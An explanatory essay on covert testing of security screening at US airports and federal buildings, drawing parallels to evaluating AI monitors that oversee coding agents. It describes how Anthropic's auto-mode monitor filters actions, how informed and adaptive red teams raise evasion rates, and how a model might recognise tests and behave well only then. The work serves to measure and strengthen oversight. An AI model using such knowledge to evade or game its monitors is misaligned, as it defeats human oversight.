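# Testing AI oversight systems against adversaries who adapt to known detectors

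## What a screening test measures and why the adversary's knowledge matters

A screening system examines a stream of people, bags, messages or computer commands and picks out those that look dangerous. Its operator can test it by sending harmless stand-ins for real threats through it and counting how many it catches. US airports have run such tests since the 1970s, according to *Covert Testing*, a web page of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US air passengers. AI companies now run similar tests on monitors, which are automated or human systems that examine an AI model's actions or outputs and flag those that look harmful. The difficulty in both fields is that real adversaries may know how the detector works and may change their approach once they see what it catches.

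### One test at an airport checkpoint

In a covert test, the people or systems being tested do not know the test is happening. For *Aviation Security* (2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, watched TSA staff run 26 covert tests at American airports. The testers first write a scenario giving the purpose of the test, the item they will carry, how they will carry it and any other relevant details. The item is a harmless stand-in for a threat, such as a simulated explosive device in a carry-on bag.

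GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) describes the day of a covert test. The team leader briefs the inspectors on their roles and on the item. The team notifies the airport police about half an hour before the start and TSA's senior official at the airport five minutes before. Both warnings are for safety and include an instruction not to alert the screeners. An inspector then joins the queue as an ordinary passenger. This cover works only if nobody recognises the inspector. Before TSA changed its rules in 2016, some testers returned to the same airports so often that screeners might well have known their faces.

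If the screener finds the item, the inspector reveals the test and it counts as a pass. If the screener misses it, the inspector walks on into the departure area and the test counts as a failure. Either way, the inspector writes down each step the screener took. After testing at the airport ends, the team leader meets the screeners and their supervisors, shows them the test items and answers questions. By law, a screener who failed must complete remedial training before returning to that task.

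Some testers do not review the test with the screeners afterward. GAO's own investigators have carried prohibited items into federal buildings, and GAO director Dave Marroni told Federal News Network in 2024 that those who got through did not reveal themselves and sometimes came back out to try another item at the same building. Skipping the review keeps the next test covert, but the screeners miss what they could have learned from it.

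The score measures the equipment, procedures and people together. In one test described in ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures*, the metal detector sounded an alarm, but the checkpoint still failed because the screener who searched the tester missed the fake device.

### A monitor watching a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI model that writes software by running commands on a computer. One example is Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic. It originally asked the user to approve commands and changes to files. In "auto mode", a monitor does most of the approving, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how.

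Low-risk actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project's own folder, go ahead without a check. Most other actions, including system commands and requests to websites, go to the monitor, which is itself a language model. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into a bad decision. It also removes the text that commands return, because an outsider could plant instructions there.

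The monitor then works in two stages. A quick pass answers yes or no, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If the quick pass flags the action, a slower pass reasons through the same material and makes the final decision. A blocked action goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for another way to do the task. A human gets involved only after three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session.

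Other monitors give each case a number. In *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of weaker models monitoring stronger ones, the monitor is instructed to work out which actions the task requires, check whether the agent went beyond them, and consider whether harmless-looking steps add up to something worse. It then assigns a suspicion score, and human auditors read only the cases with the top 1% of scores. The alarm threshold is the score at which a case gets flagged. In practice, it tends to be set by how many cases reviewers have time to read, rather than by a judgment about how suspicious is too suspicious. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) formalizes this relationship, with review capacity fixing the share of harmless cases that a team can flag, and that share fixing the threshold.

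### The rates and the threshold

Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 coding sessions from 0 to 100, and 100 of the sessions are harmful. These counts are invented:

| Flag scores at or above | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 | 5 | 990 | 8,910 |
| 70 | 80 | 20 | 297 | 9,603 |
| 90 | 55 | 45 | 99 | 9,801 |

In the row for a threshold of 70, the 100 harmful sessions serve as test items. The detection rate is the share of test items that the system catches, which is 80%. The evasion rate is the share that it misses, or one minus the detection rate, which is 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags, which is 297 of 9,900, or 3%.

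The base rate is the share of real threats among everything the system screens. If the 10,000 sessions were ordinary traffic, it would be 1%. A test cannot measure the base rate, because the testers decide how many items to plant.

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 catches 15 more harmful sessions but adds 693 false alarms. Raising it from 70 to 90 removes 198 false alarms but misses 25 more harmful sessions. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better monitor. A team that can review at most 1% of harmless sessions has to set the threshold at 90 and accept missing 45 harmful ones.

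Some monitors cannot meet such a budget. If 3% of harmless sessions receive the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything flags at least 3% of harmless sessions, so a team with a 1% budget has no usable threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* calls this minimum rate a saturation floor.

Anthropic's two stages show the same tradeoff in practice. The quick pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the slower pass cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic argues that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the user would otherwise do. It is a large improvement for someone who would have switched off all checks, but arguably a step back for someone who reads every command carefully.

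The base rate matters most to the person reading the flags. At a threshold of 70 and a base rate of 1%, the reviewer opens 377 flagged sessions and finds 80 harmful ones, roughly one in five. If harmful sessions were ten times rarer and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, the reviewer would find 8 harmful sessions among about 308 flags, or one in 38.

Detection rates and false alarm rates also need different evidence. Covert tests can measure detection because the testers know how many threats they planted. They plant only threats, however, so they cannot show how often a checkpoint stops harmless people. A guard who emptied every bag by hand would score very well on such a test while delaying every visitor. Ordinary traffic can show how often harmless people are stopped, but not the detection rate. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) reports that guards at US federal buildings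 found more than 750,000 prohibited items in four years, but a detection rate cannot be calculated from that total because the number they missed is unknown.

### Four adversaries, four evasion rates

The 80% detection rate in the table came with no description of who was behind the harmful sessions. It needs one.

A *careless* adversary breaks a rule without trying to hide it. GAO's investigators imitated this case at federal buildings by carrying pepper spray, a baton and a multi-purpose tool with a knife, which Marroni described as things that someone might bring by mistake. Coding agents can also be careless. Two of the four causes of dangerous actions that Anthropic lists are honest mistakes and overeagerness, where the agent tries to help but goes further than the user allowed.

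A *determined but uninformed* adversary intends to get past the detector and hides the attempt, but can only guess how the detector works. An *informed* adversary knows how it works, fully or partly. TSA describes its testers as experts with insider knowledge. Partial knowledge can be easy to get. Anthropic has published what its monitor receives and the broad groups of rules it applies, so anyone who has read that account is somewhat informed.

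An *adaptive* adversary changes approach in response to what the detector does. TSA's testers do this too, starting again with harder tests once officers begin to find the old ones consistently. Adapting is a separate advantage from knowing the detector in advance, because an adversary who starts with no knowledge can still learn from each refusal. An informed adversary may get only one try, which leaves no chance to adapt.

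Suppose a red team, meaning a group assigned to act as the adversary, tests the same invented monitor with its threshold fixed at 70. The team runs 100 harmful sessions in each of four roles. As careless users, its members get 8 sessions through. They get 20 through as determined but uninformed attackers, and 45 as informed attackers. As adaptive attackers, with ten rounds to try, watch and adjust before the sessions that count, they get 70 through. The monitor and its false alarm rate stay the same throughout, but its evasion rate ranges from 8% to 70% depending on the role the red team plays.

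Averaging the results into a single number is also inadequate, because the average depends largely on the mix of cases the test's designer chooses. A test set with 80 careless cases and 20 informed ones would give an evasion rate of about 15%, and the reverse mix about 38%. The adaptive figure should also be reported with the number of rounds, because it was 70% after ten rounds and might have been 25% after one.

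TSA acknowledges that scores can depend heavily on the choice of test. Its web page says that it would be simple to return to the test kits used before the September 2001 attacks, and that doing so would produce success rates in the high 90s. Those kits amounted to a static test, which is a fixed set of cases chosen without regard to the detector under test.

The order of the four rates in the invented example is plausible, but real rates can fall in a different order. Anthropic's monitor missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it should not go. The well-meaning agent's actions were harder to catch, apparently because they looked like reasonable problem-solving. The two sets also contain different kinds of action, which limits the comparison. The artificial attempts were a static test, so 5.7% is a poor estimate of the miss rate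 against an adversary who adapts.

For AI systems, the adversary may be the model being monitored. AI control refers to safety measures meant to hold even if that model is trying to cause harm. These measures assume the model is uncooperative because nobody can yet count on models to cooperate. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* observes that models still occasionally misbehave despite progress in alignment, the work of making them want what their developers intend. Such a model may also have evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested, which complicates testing.

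### Estimating a rate and finding a weakness

People run tests for two purposes and often confuse them. One is to estimate the share of test items that would get through across all sites, and the other is to find any weakness at all. A test designed to do one well usually does the other badly.

To estimate a rate, testers need to choose sites at random, use the same kinds of item everywhere, and keep the tests unchanged throughout. TSA designed a programme this way in 2007, with 1,600 tests in each of three groups of airports over six months. It ran the same tests everywhere instead of concentrating on the airports at greatest risk, because a national baseline required it. It also kept the test requirements unchanged for the first cycle, although testers looking for weaknesses would want to change them as soon as they found something interesting.

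TSA's national testing team searched for weaknesses by using intelligence about likely attacks to choose its airports and test items. GAO concluded that the team's results could identify vulnerabilities but could not measure performance, because the team had not used probability sampling, in which chance decides which sites are tested. Getting one item past screening still proves that a weakness exists, however the team chose the airport. A run of failed attempts is much weaker evidence that screening works, since the next idea might have succeeded.

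TSA has described the purpose of its covert tests inconsistently. In *News & Happenings* (2008), a statement issued the day GAO published that audit, TSA said the programme probed for vulnerabilities and denied that it tested how good the officers were. TSA's web page on covert testing, archived in 2009, describes the tests as both a tool for finding vulnerabilities and a measure of system-wide effectiveness.

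Suppose a red team tries ten approaches against a monitor, once each, and only the tenth works. The team repeats that approach ten more times, and it works every time. The team then reports a 55% evasion rate, because 11 of its 20 attempts succeeded. That figure mostly reflects how many times the team repeated the successful approach. Had it stopped after the first ten attempts, the rate would have been 10%. An adversary who could search in the same way would settle on the tenth approach and get through nearly every time, while one who picked blindly among the ten and had a single try would succeed about one time in ten.

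One test can serve both purposes if the testers limit their claims to the scenario they tested. Since 2016, TSA's national team has chosen scenarios by threat, then randomly selected airports from different regions and size groups. For one scenario, it ran 280 tests at larger airports using certain types of explosive device in carry-on bags. Such tests can estimate the detection rate for those devices in carry-on bags at larger airports, with precision that depends on the number of tests, but they can't estimate a detection rate for threats in general.

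AI companies have run into the same problem. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic which ones its monitor missed. Anthropic strengthened the monitor, and Apollo tested it again, adding attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo built the attacks to find where the monitor fails.

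## Covert tests of working checkpoints, 1978 to 2026

Public results from covert tests in the United States span almost fifty years, with overall miss rates from 11% to 100%. Much of that variation probably comes from who did the testing, what they carried and where they carried it, so a miss rate means little without those details.

### Informed inspectors, easy tests

In January 1973, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began requiring airlines to screen every passenger. Most airlines hired security firms for the work, and FAA inspectors tested the firms by posing as passengers and carrying test weapons. In about 700 tests of X-ray screening in 1978, screeners found roughly 87% of the weapons. Kenneth Mead of the General Accounting Office told Congress in *FAA's Preboard Passenger Screening Process* (1987) that the FAA and the airlines had considered the 13% miss rate "significant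 and alarming". Screeners found 89% of the weapons in tests in 1981 and 83% in 1982.

The most complete official figures cover the last four months of 1986. GAO reported in an April 1987 fact sheet that screeners missed the test object in 496 of 2,419 tests, or about 20%. Detection rates were similar for bag X-rays, metal detectors and hand searches, but varied widely by airport. Across 28 major airports they ranged from 34% to 99%, with most between 70% and 90%.

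Later GAO documents date the 20% figure to 1987, the year it was published. GAO's *FAA's Implementation of a Performance Standard for Passenger Screening Process* (1987) reports the same result over a longer period, with 80% detection over ten months. GAO based that testimony on more than 6,000 FAA tests. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the longer series may well include the shorter one. At the shorter series' rate of 2,419 tests in four months, FAA would have run about 6,000 in ten.

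The inspectors worked for the agency that wrote the screening rules and knew the procedures well, but FAA's test rules kept them from using that knowledge. The rules limited what else could be in the bag and forbade inspectors to hide the weapon among the contents, which a real attacker could do. Screeners also knew some inspectors by sight, and FAA acknowledged that this might explain high scores at certain airports. Screeners missed one object in five, and Mead concluded that even this result might overstate how well screening worked.

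GAO staff saw one of those misses. An X-ray operator correctly flagged a mock pipe bomb, but a second screener searched the bag by hand, didn't recognise the bomb, put it back and cleared the tester to go to the gate. Anthropic's two-stage monitor for coding agents can make the same kind of error, because its slower second pass can clear an action that the quick first pass correctly flagged.

### A score that rose while detection fell

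By the late 1990s, FAA inspectors were testing checkpoints with two kinds of item. One was a standard set of objects, such as guns, and an airline could be liable for up to $11,000 if its screeners missed one. The other was a more sophisticated simulated bomb, which was harder to find. The FAA regarded these simulated bombs as a training tool and fined nobody for missing them.

The public figures stop here because the FAA began treating its test results as sensitive security information in 1997. The GAO could still read them, and testified in April 2000 that screeners' detection was "not improving, and in some cases is worsening".

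FAA had meanwhile reported that it was close to its goal for finding dangerous objects in carry-on bags. According to GAO's June 2000 report, FAA pooled its tests with easy standard objects and its tests with simulated bombs into one detection rate. In fiscal year 1999 its inspectors ran a larger share of the easy tests, so the pooled rate rose even though detection fell for both kinds.

The real rates are secret, but invented ones show the arithmetic:

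| | Standard objects found | Simulated bombs found | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 400 of 500 (80%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 60% |
| Second year | 624 of 800 (78%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 69% |

FAA officials told GAO that individual inspectors chose which item to carry, and that nobody had considered how a change in the mix of items would affect the results. They kept the pooled measure because the Department of Transportation wanted to limit the number of its official goals. A pooled score for an AI monitor can mislead in the same way if the mix of attacks changes between versions.

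In 1998 FAA and another country, which GAO did not name, tested screeners in both places with the same objects and procedures. The other country's screeners had more than twice the detection rate of the Americans. GAO could not publish either rate, but the American rate must have been below 50%, because the other country's rate could not exceed 100%. That is far below the 1987 rate of 80%, but we cannot tell how much of the gap came from harder objects and how much from weaker screening.

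GAO told the Senate on September 20, 2001 that "as testing gets more realistic", meaning closer to what a terrorist might try, "screeners' performance declines significantly". The testimony cites the June 2000 report for its findings on screeners. The public version of that report describes the simulated bombs as harder to detect but does not make the claim about declining performance. The figures behind the claim remain secret, so readers have only GAO's word that performance declines and cannot tell by how much.

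### The FAA Red Team and its whistleblower

After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Scotland in 1988, the FAA set up a Red Team at its headquarters to attack airport security as terrorists might. The team had between four and eight members at a time, according to an investigation by the Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General (2002). They were security specialists with inside knowledge, exempt from the test rules that bound ordinary FAA inspectors. Bogdan Dzakovic, a former air marshal, joined in 1995 and led some of the team's missions.

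About a month after the September 2001 attacks, Dzakovic filed a whistleblower complaint against FAA. He later told the national commission on the attacks that the team had breached security "up to 90% of the time". Dzakovic (2003), in *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic to the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks*, gave these particulars:

- In 1996, over six months at a major European airport, the team got 31 of 31 simulated bombs onto US aircraft in checked baggage.
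- In a national study, more than two thirds of the firearms that the team carried got past security.
- In 1998, the team defeated the system controlling access to secure areas at a major US airport in about 85% of attempts.
- Also in 1998, the team tested checkpoints at several US airports and got roughly the reverse of the local FAA offices' results. Where a local office reported 90% detection, the Red Team found about 10%, and at one airport about 3%.

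The 1998 checkpoint comparison matters most for anyone testing a detector, because two kinds of tester tested the same airports. The local offices ran a static test, with a fixed set of objects and rules that the screening firms knew in advance. The Red Team was an informed adversary. If Dzakovic's numbers are right, checkpoints missed one item in ten in the local offices' tests and nine in ten in the Red Team's. Some of that gap may have another cause, because screeners sometimes recognised the local inspectors. Dzakovic also did not report how many tests either side ran.

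These figures come from one man, who was in a dispute with his employer when he gave them. The inspector general's investigation supports part of his account. It found that the Red Team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence, and confirmed that the local offices' tests were less rigorous. It also referred to tests at Frankfurt in 1996 in which every attempt exposed a failure, which fits his story of the 31 bombs. The inspector general's office did not publish its own failure rates.

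The inspector general found no evidence to support Dzakovic's central charge, that FAA managers had deliberately buried the results. The team had filed a written report after each trip and had gone back to some airports, including San Juan, which Dzakovic said his manager had told him not to revisit. But nobody at headquarters tracked whether airlines fixed the problems the team found, and team members heard so little about any follow-up that they assumed there was none.

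The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles whistleblower complaints from federal employees, sent the findings to the President and Congress. Special Counsel Elaine Kaplan wrote that the investigation had not substantiated a cover-up but had substantiated "the crux" of the complaint, that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the Red Team, creating a substantial and specific danger to public safety. Dzakovic rejected the investigation as a whitewash and said the inspector general had not interviewed many of his witnesses.

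The two sides also disagree about advance notice. In August 1999 the team's manager told members to contact the FAA's security manager at an airport before testing its explosives-detection machines for checked bags. Dzakovic says the next two airports scored 100%, and scores dropped back to their usual low level once he stopped giving notice. The manager told investigators that the team kept arriving to find machines out of service or without a trained operator, and that the calls did not give away the exact date. The inspector general's staff found slightly more failures after August 1999 than before.

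That comparison is inconclusive. Dzakovic says he gave notice on only two trips, so the results from after August 1999 include tests he ran without notice. Two perfect scores are also weak evidence for his side.

One reason so little changed is that FAA could fine airlines only on the basis of standard criteria, which the screening firms already knew. FAA held that Red Team results could not support a fine because the team's methods went beyond those criteria. Airlines could therefore be fined for failing predictable tests but not for failing tests that resembled an attack. This gave screening firms little reason to prepare for anything but the standard objects.

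### The leaked tests of 2015 and 2017

After the 2001 attacks, Congress moved screening from the airlines to the new TSA. The FAA's Red Team stopped testing, and the transportation inspector general's staff ran covert tests in the interim. They reported "an alarmingly high incidence of testing failures" but gave no number. By April 2004, TSA was part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). That month the DHS inspector general, Clark Kent Ervin, told Congress that government and private screeners had performed "equally poorly", The Washington Times (2004) reported. He also gave no failure rate that the newspaper could publish.

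A miss rate finally became public in June 2015, through a leak. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported in the ABC News article *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* that undercover testers had taken mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, or 96%. Their sources were officials who had heard a briefing on the DHS inspector general's results.

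John Roth, the inspector general at the time, did not confirm the count in his public testimony that November, because TSA classifies such results as secret. In *TSA*, Roth (2015) did call the results "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across every airport. He blamed equipment, procedures and human error, and said that his staff had found whole layers of security missing. He also said the tests covered eight airports, whereas ABC News had reported dozens. Eight is the better figure, because Roth ran the office that did the tests, while ABC's sources were passing on a briefing.

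The DHS Office of Inspector General tested checkpoints again in 2017, at 20 airports. Its one-paragraph public summary, *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), lists weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, and makes eight recommendations. It does not give detection rates or describe the test items.

The 80% failure rate that people attach to these tests is weakly supported, because journalists suggested the number and their source only agreed that it was roughly right. In *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017), the source said that screening had failed more than half the time. ABC News asked whether the rate was 80%, and the source replied, "You are in the ballpark."

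The source also described 2017 as an improvement on 2015, but the two sets of tests had different aims. Donald Bumgardner, an official in the inspector general's office, told a House committee that the 2015 tests examined body scanners, their software and the screeners who resolved the alarms, while the 2017 tests examined checkpoint equipment and screeners more broadly (Bumgardner, 2019, *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations*). The fall from 96% to about 80% could reflect better screening or tests that were easier on average.

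### "Super terrorists" or ordinary auditors

TSA already had an argument for discounting results like these. In 2013, after a tester with a fake bomb got through Newark airport, John Pistole, then TSA's administrator, told a House hearing that the agency's testers were "super terrorists". He said they "know exactly what our protocols are" and could devise things that "not even the best terrorists would be able to do".

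Pistole was speaking about TSA's own Red Team, which does consist of insiders, two years before Fishel and colleagues repeated his words in their 2015 story. The 2015 testers worked for the inspector general, and Roth described them as auditors "without any special knowledge or training". The story called them "Red Teams" too, so a reader could easily mistake Pistole's objection for an answer to the 67 misses.

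When testers with no special knowledge get through nearly every time, a better-prepared attacker should do at least as well, so the testers' evasion rate is a rough minimum for anyone more capable. The evasion rate of experts who know every procedure is closer to a maximum. Pistole's objection was sound in one respect, because such experts may get through nearly every time at a checkpoint that would still stop most people who lack their knowledge.

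A low evasion rate among experts who tried hard is evidence that weaker attackers would fail too, but a low rate among amateurs reveals little about experts. Even the highest evasion rate that experts achieve is only an approximate maximum, because a small team with a few weeks can overlook an approach that a patient attacker would find.

If the leaked count is right, the 2015 result is the more worrying kind. But Roth's phrase describes only the people who carried out the tests, not how much help they had in planning them. His office had published a penetration test of the previous generation of body scanners in 2011, so whoever designed the 2015 tests could draw on experience that an ordinary passenger lacks. DHS officials also pointed out that airports have other layers of security, including bomb-sniffing dogs. Getting an item past the checkpoint is one step in an attack, so a 96% evasion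 rate there doesn't mean 96% of attacks would succeed.

Bumgardner said that the inspector general's covert tests since 2014 had produced findings consistent with TSA's own internal testing in the same areas. If outside auditors found much the same problems as TSA's experts, inside knowledge can't explain all of the experts' success. But Bumgardner was comparing findings and conclusions, and may not have meant that the miss rates matched.

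The same argument will come up when a red team beats an AI monitor after reading its instructions. The developer may object that no real adversary would know so much. To support that objection, the developer needs the evasion rate of a second team that had not read the instructions.

### Federal buildings and veterans' hospitals

About 13,000 contract guards screen visitors to US federal buildings under the Federal Protective Service (FPS). In 2010, GAO reported that guards had identified prohibited items in 18 of 53 covert tests run by FPS. In GAO's own tests in 2009, investigators carried bomb components into federal buildings without any guard noticing.

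GAO tested guards again for an audit it published in 2025, after releasing preliminary results in July 2024. Investigators posing as careless visitors tried to carry a bag containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool into 14 federal buildings. Guards found the item in 14 of 27 tests. GAO chose buildings that varied in size, region and risk, and did not claim they represented all federal buildings. Because there were only 27 tests, the true detection rate even for these buildings could be well above or below half.

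FPS's internal tests seem to have produced similar results. GAO examined 529 test records from fiscal years 2020 to 2023 and excluded 41, either because the test didn't involve a prohibited item or because the written account didn't support the recorded result or had too little detail to show that a test had happened. Guards missed the item in about half of the remaining 488 tests.

GAO called the two results consistent, but their similarity adds less support than it seems to, because two tests of different difficulty can both come out at 50%. FPS testers sometimes carried simulated bombs, while GAO's investigators carried none in this round. GAO also judged the FPS records too unreliable to show which items the testers had used overall.

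The most extreme result in the record comes from GAO's *Facility Security* (2026), which describes unannounced visits to 30 Department of Veterans Affairs medical facilities. At every one, an investigator carried in a prohibited weapon and no staff member detected it. Again, GAO chose the sites for variety, not at random.

Only two of the 30 facilities had metal detectors. The other 28 had little for testers to evade, so the result mainly shows that people can carry weapons into buildings that don't screen for them. The department doesn't screen at most sites because it is trying to keep its hospitals open and welcoming to patients. The misses at the two sites with detectors are more informative about screening, but two tests are very few. An AI monitor could get an equally bad score if a red team used only actions that the operator never sends to it. The operator would need to send the monitor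 more of those actions, because even a more capable monitor can't detect what it doesn't receive.

GAO added a test that needed no equipment. In 26 visits, an investigator drank in plain view from a bottle labelled as vodka, which the hospitals prohibit, and in 25 of them no staff confronted the investigator. Some staff may have noticed and chosen not to act, but the test recorded only whether someone stepped in, so it cannot show how often this happened.

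### Why the figures do not form a trend

Side by side, the miss rates look like a long decline in security:

| Tests | Testers | Items carried | Missed | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airports, 1978 | FAA inspectors | Test weapons in X-rayed bags | 13% of about 700 | Official |
| Airports, late 1986 | FAA inspectors | Standard test objects | 496 of 2,419 (about 20%) | Official |
| Airports, 1998 | FAA Red Team | Not public | About 90% where local offices reported 10% | Whistleblower |
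| Airports, reported 2015 | Inspector general's auditors | Mock explosives or banned weapons | 67 of 70 (96%) | Leak |
| Airports, 2017 | Inspector general's office | Not public | Roughly 80% | Leak |
| Federal buildings, reported 2010 | FPS | Prohibited items | 35 of 53 (66%) | Official |
| Federal buildings, 2020–2023 | FPS | Various, poorly recorded | About half of 488 | Official |
| Federal buildings, reported 2024 | GAO investigators | Baton, pepper spray or multi-tool | 13 of 27 (48%) | Official |
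| Veterans' hospitals, reported 2026 | GAO investigators | A prohibited weapon | 30 of 30 | Official |

Almost everything else in the table changes along with the miss rate. Inspectors in the early airport tests worked under strict rules, while later testers had far more freedom. The last four rows cover buildings other than airports, which had different guards, less equipment and sometimes no screening.

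GAO has been inconsistent about whether even the earliest figures can be compared. In 1987 it declined to compare FAA's new results with its old ones because each evaluation had used a different approach and sample size. By September 2001 it described the 1978 and 1987 results as coming from the same type of test and said that unpublished data for 1991 to 1999 continued a "declining trend". GAO had seen the secret data, so its statement about the 1990s deserves some weight. The evidence for the earlier part of the trend is weaker because it leaves out the 1981 detection rate of 89%, which was higher than the 1978 rate.

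Secrecy also affects which numbers become public. The government has withheld its airport detection rates since 1997, and the later airport figures in the table are public because a whistleblower testified or an official talked to a reporter. People have more reason to pass on an alarming result than a reassuring one, so the airport figures after 1987 may be worse than the typical secret result.

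The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from tests of doors and gates, not checkpoints. In 1998 and 1999, the transportation inspector general's staff tried to enter secure areas at eight major airports and succeeded in 68% of their tests. They published the results in November 1999 and tested again from that December to the following March, when they got in more than 30% of the time. The same office tested the same kind of barrier a few months apart, so the drop probably reflects a real change at the airports. It is unknown whether the change lasted, and it may have been temporary, because staff have good reason to be more careful just after reading about a failed test.

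## Audits that found the tests themselves unreliable

A covert test gives a misleading result if screeners realise it is a test. An agency can find out how often that happens by having strangers repeat its tests and comparing the scores. TSA did this twice between 2015 and 2018, and both times screeners did worse against the strangers.

### The same tests, run by strangers

Starting in 2007, TSA's Office of Security Operations had airports test their own checkpoints. GAO reported in 2016 that local TSA officials recruited the testers and that the airports ran about 6,500 tests a year. TSA headquarters became suspicious because some airports had high detection rates on tests that other airports found harder.

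In 2015 headquarters hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports. The contractor's results differed from the local results at most of them, and TSA officials told GAO that screeners had done worse against the contractor's testers. The officials concluded that the earlier pass rates had probably been too high. The rates are classified. The contractor tested later than the local staff, so a real decline in screening could explain some of the difference, but a decline at so many airports at once seems unlikely.

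Outside testers don't always produce lower scores. TSA screeners also take an annual skills exam, which an outside contractor used to grade. When TSA's own staff took over the grading in 2010, the pass rate dipped, and officials told GAO that the new graders were less flexible. The pass rate rose again in 2015, after TSA began allowing practice runs before the graded attempt. Both changes in the pass rate may have had little to do with how well screeners did their jobs.

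TSA made the comparison of covert tests permanent in 2016. Local teams kept testing their own airports, using scenarios that headquarters assigned every six months. Each quarter, headquarters picked three of those scenarios and sent its own teams to run them. About 30 TSA screeners and supervisors served on the headquarters teams, and none had any connection with the airports they tested. If both sets of teams followed the same instructions, their national detection rates should have been close. TSA set a maximum gap between the two rates, in percentage points, but keeps the figure secret.

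For its 2019 audit, GAO analysed the records of about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of fiscal year 2018. It counted only scenarios that both kinds of team had run, and left out tests of enhanced screening, the fuller search that high-risk passengers receive, because screeners find more items that way. GAO compared the two kinds of team's detection rates over three six-month periods. For items carried on the body or in carry-on bags, the headquarters teams recorded lower rates in every period, and the gap always exceeded TSA's limit. The gap for items in checked bags always stayed within the limit.

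GAO's local rates included small airports, which headquarters teams rarely visited, and this alone could produce a gap. Suppose screeners find 50% of items at large airports and 70% at small ones, whoever does the testing. Headquarters teams that visit only large airports would record 50%, while local teams that run 30% of their tests at small airports would record 56%, even if no screener recognised a tester. TSA's method avoids this problem by comparing only the roughly 120 airports that both kinds of team test, and the contractor's comparison avoided it by covering the same 40 airports on both sides. The two comparisons have different flaws, but both found higher detection rates in local tests, so local tests probably did overstate detection.

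The checked-bag results fit that explanation. Checkpoint screeners see the tester, while checked-bag screeners mostly see a bag that a machine has already scanned, so recognizing the tester would help much more at the checkpoint. But the machine also leaves less of the decision to the screener, which could also explain why the two rates are close.

From fiscal year 2018, TSA included the gap in the annual evaluations of the officials who run security at each airport. This is a better target than the local detection rate, because an airport can't improve its standing by making its own tests easier. The gap narrowed in 2016, after headquarters showed airport officials the contractor's results, and generally narrowed again between the last six months of fiscal year 2017 and the first six months of 2018. A narrower gap may mean only that local teams have started running stricter tests, not that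 screeners are finding more.

Meanwhile, TSA had been reporting the inflated local detection rates to the White House Office of Management and Budget every quarter as a measure of performance. In October 2018 it told the office that it was reassessing the data, and expected to have new measures by fiscal year 2020.

### How screeners knew

GAO's auditors watched three local tests at one airport, and screeners passed all three. The TSA official in charge of testing was at the checkpoint, and his presence may have warned them of the tests. Airport staff said he was routinely there. At three other airports, the auditors watched 19 headquarters tests and saw numerous failures, although GAO could not publish the count. These are too few tests, at too few airports, to measure the effect of the official's presence.

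At another airport, a screener told the auditors that colleagues often knew a test was under way because officials used the same bag every time. This is one person's account, but the mistake is easy to make, and a familiar bag can reveal a test even when nobody recognises the tester.

Officials at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted for its 2016 audit also reported difficulty finding testers whom nobody would recognise. One small airport relied on new hires, members of the National Guard and employees of other federal agencies. In guidance issued in December 2016 and January 2017, TSA told airports to vary test times and to stop recruiting testers from the airport under test. After TSA had issued that guidance, the auditors heard about the reused bag and saw the official at the checkpoint.

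Warnings have also come from inside the agency. Defense Daily reported that in 2009 the DHS inspector general investigated a message on TSA's internal network that described the inspector general's testers and methods. A senior TSA official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never told the inspector general about it. If he had, the inspector general could have stopped the tests or discounted their results.

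Some simple arithmetic shows how much recognition can distort a score. Let *d* be the detection rate when screeners don't recognise the test, and *r* the share of tests that they do recognise. If they catch every item in the tests they recognise, the recorded detection rate is

*r* + (1 − *r*) × *d*

If screeners recognise 20% of tests and catch every item in them, a checkpoint that would otherwise catch half the items scores 60%, a gain of 10 points. A checkpoint that would otherwise catch only 20% scores 36%, a gain of 16 points. Recognised tests therefore inflate scores most at the weakest checkpoints, where accurate tests are most needed. The same arithmetic applies to an AI model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

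The same formula can also estimate the share of local tests that screeners recognised. If local teams record 60% and headquarters teams 50%, then screeners recognised about 20% of the local tests. This estimate assumes that nobody recognised the headquarters teams. The usual advance notice also went out before the headquarters tests, so even those rates may be somewhat too high.

Differences in the test items cause another kind of error. About 80 local teams built their own items. TSA sent them written instructions and kits with some of the parts, such as simulated explosive, and they bought the rest. TSA officials told GAO that differences in construction could make an item easier or harder to find. Random differences would mostly cancel out in a national average, but they would still distort a comparison between two airports, because each airport would have faced its own version of the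 test. AI companies would have the same problem if separate teams wrote their own attacks from one brief and then compared the scores of different monitors.

### Keeping tests covert and results honest

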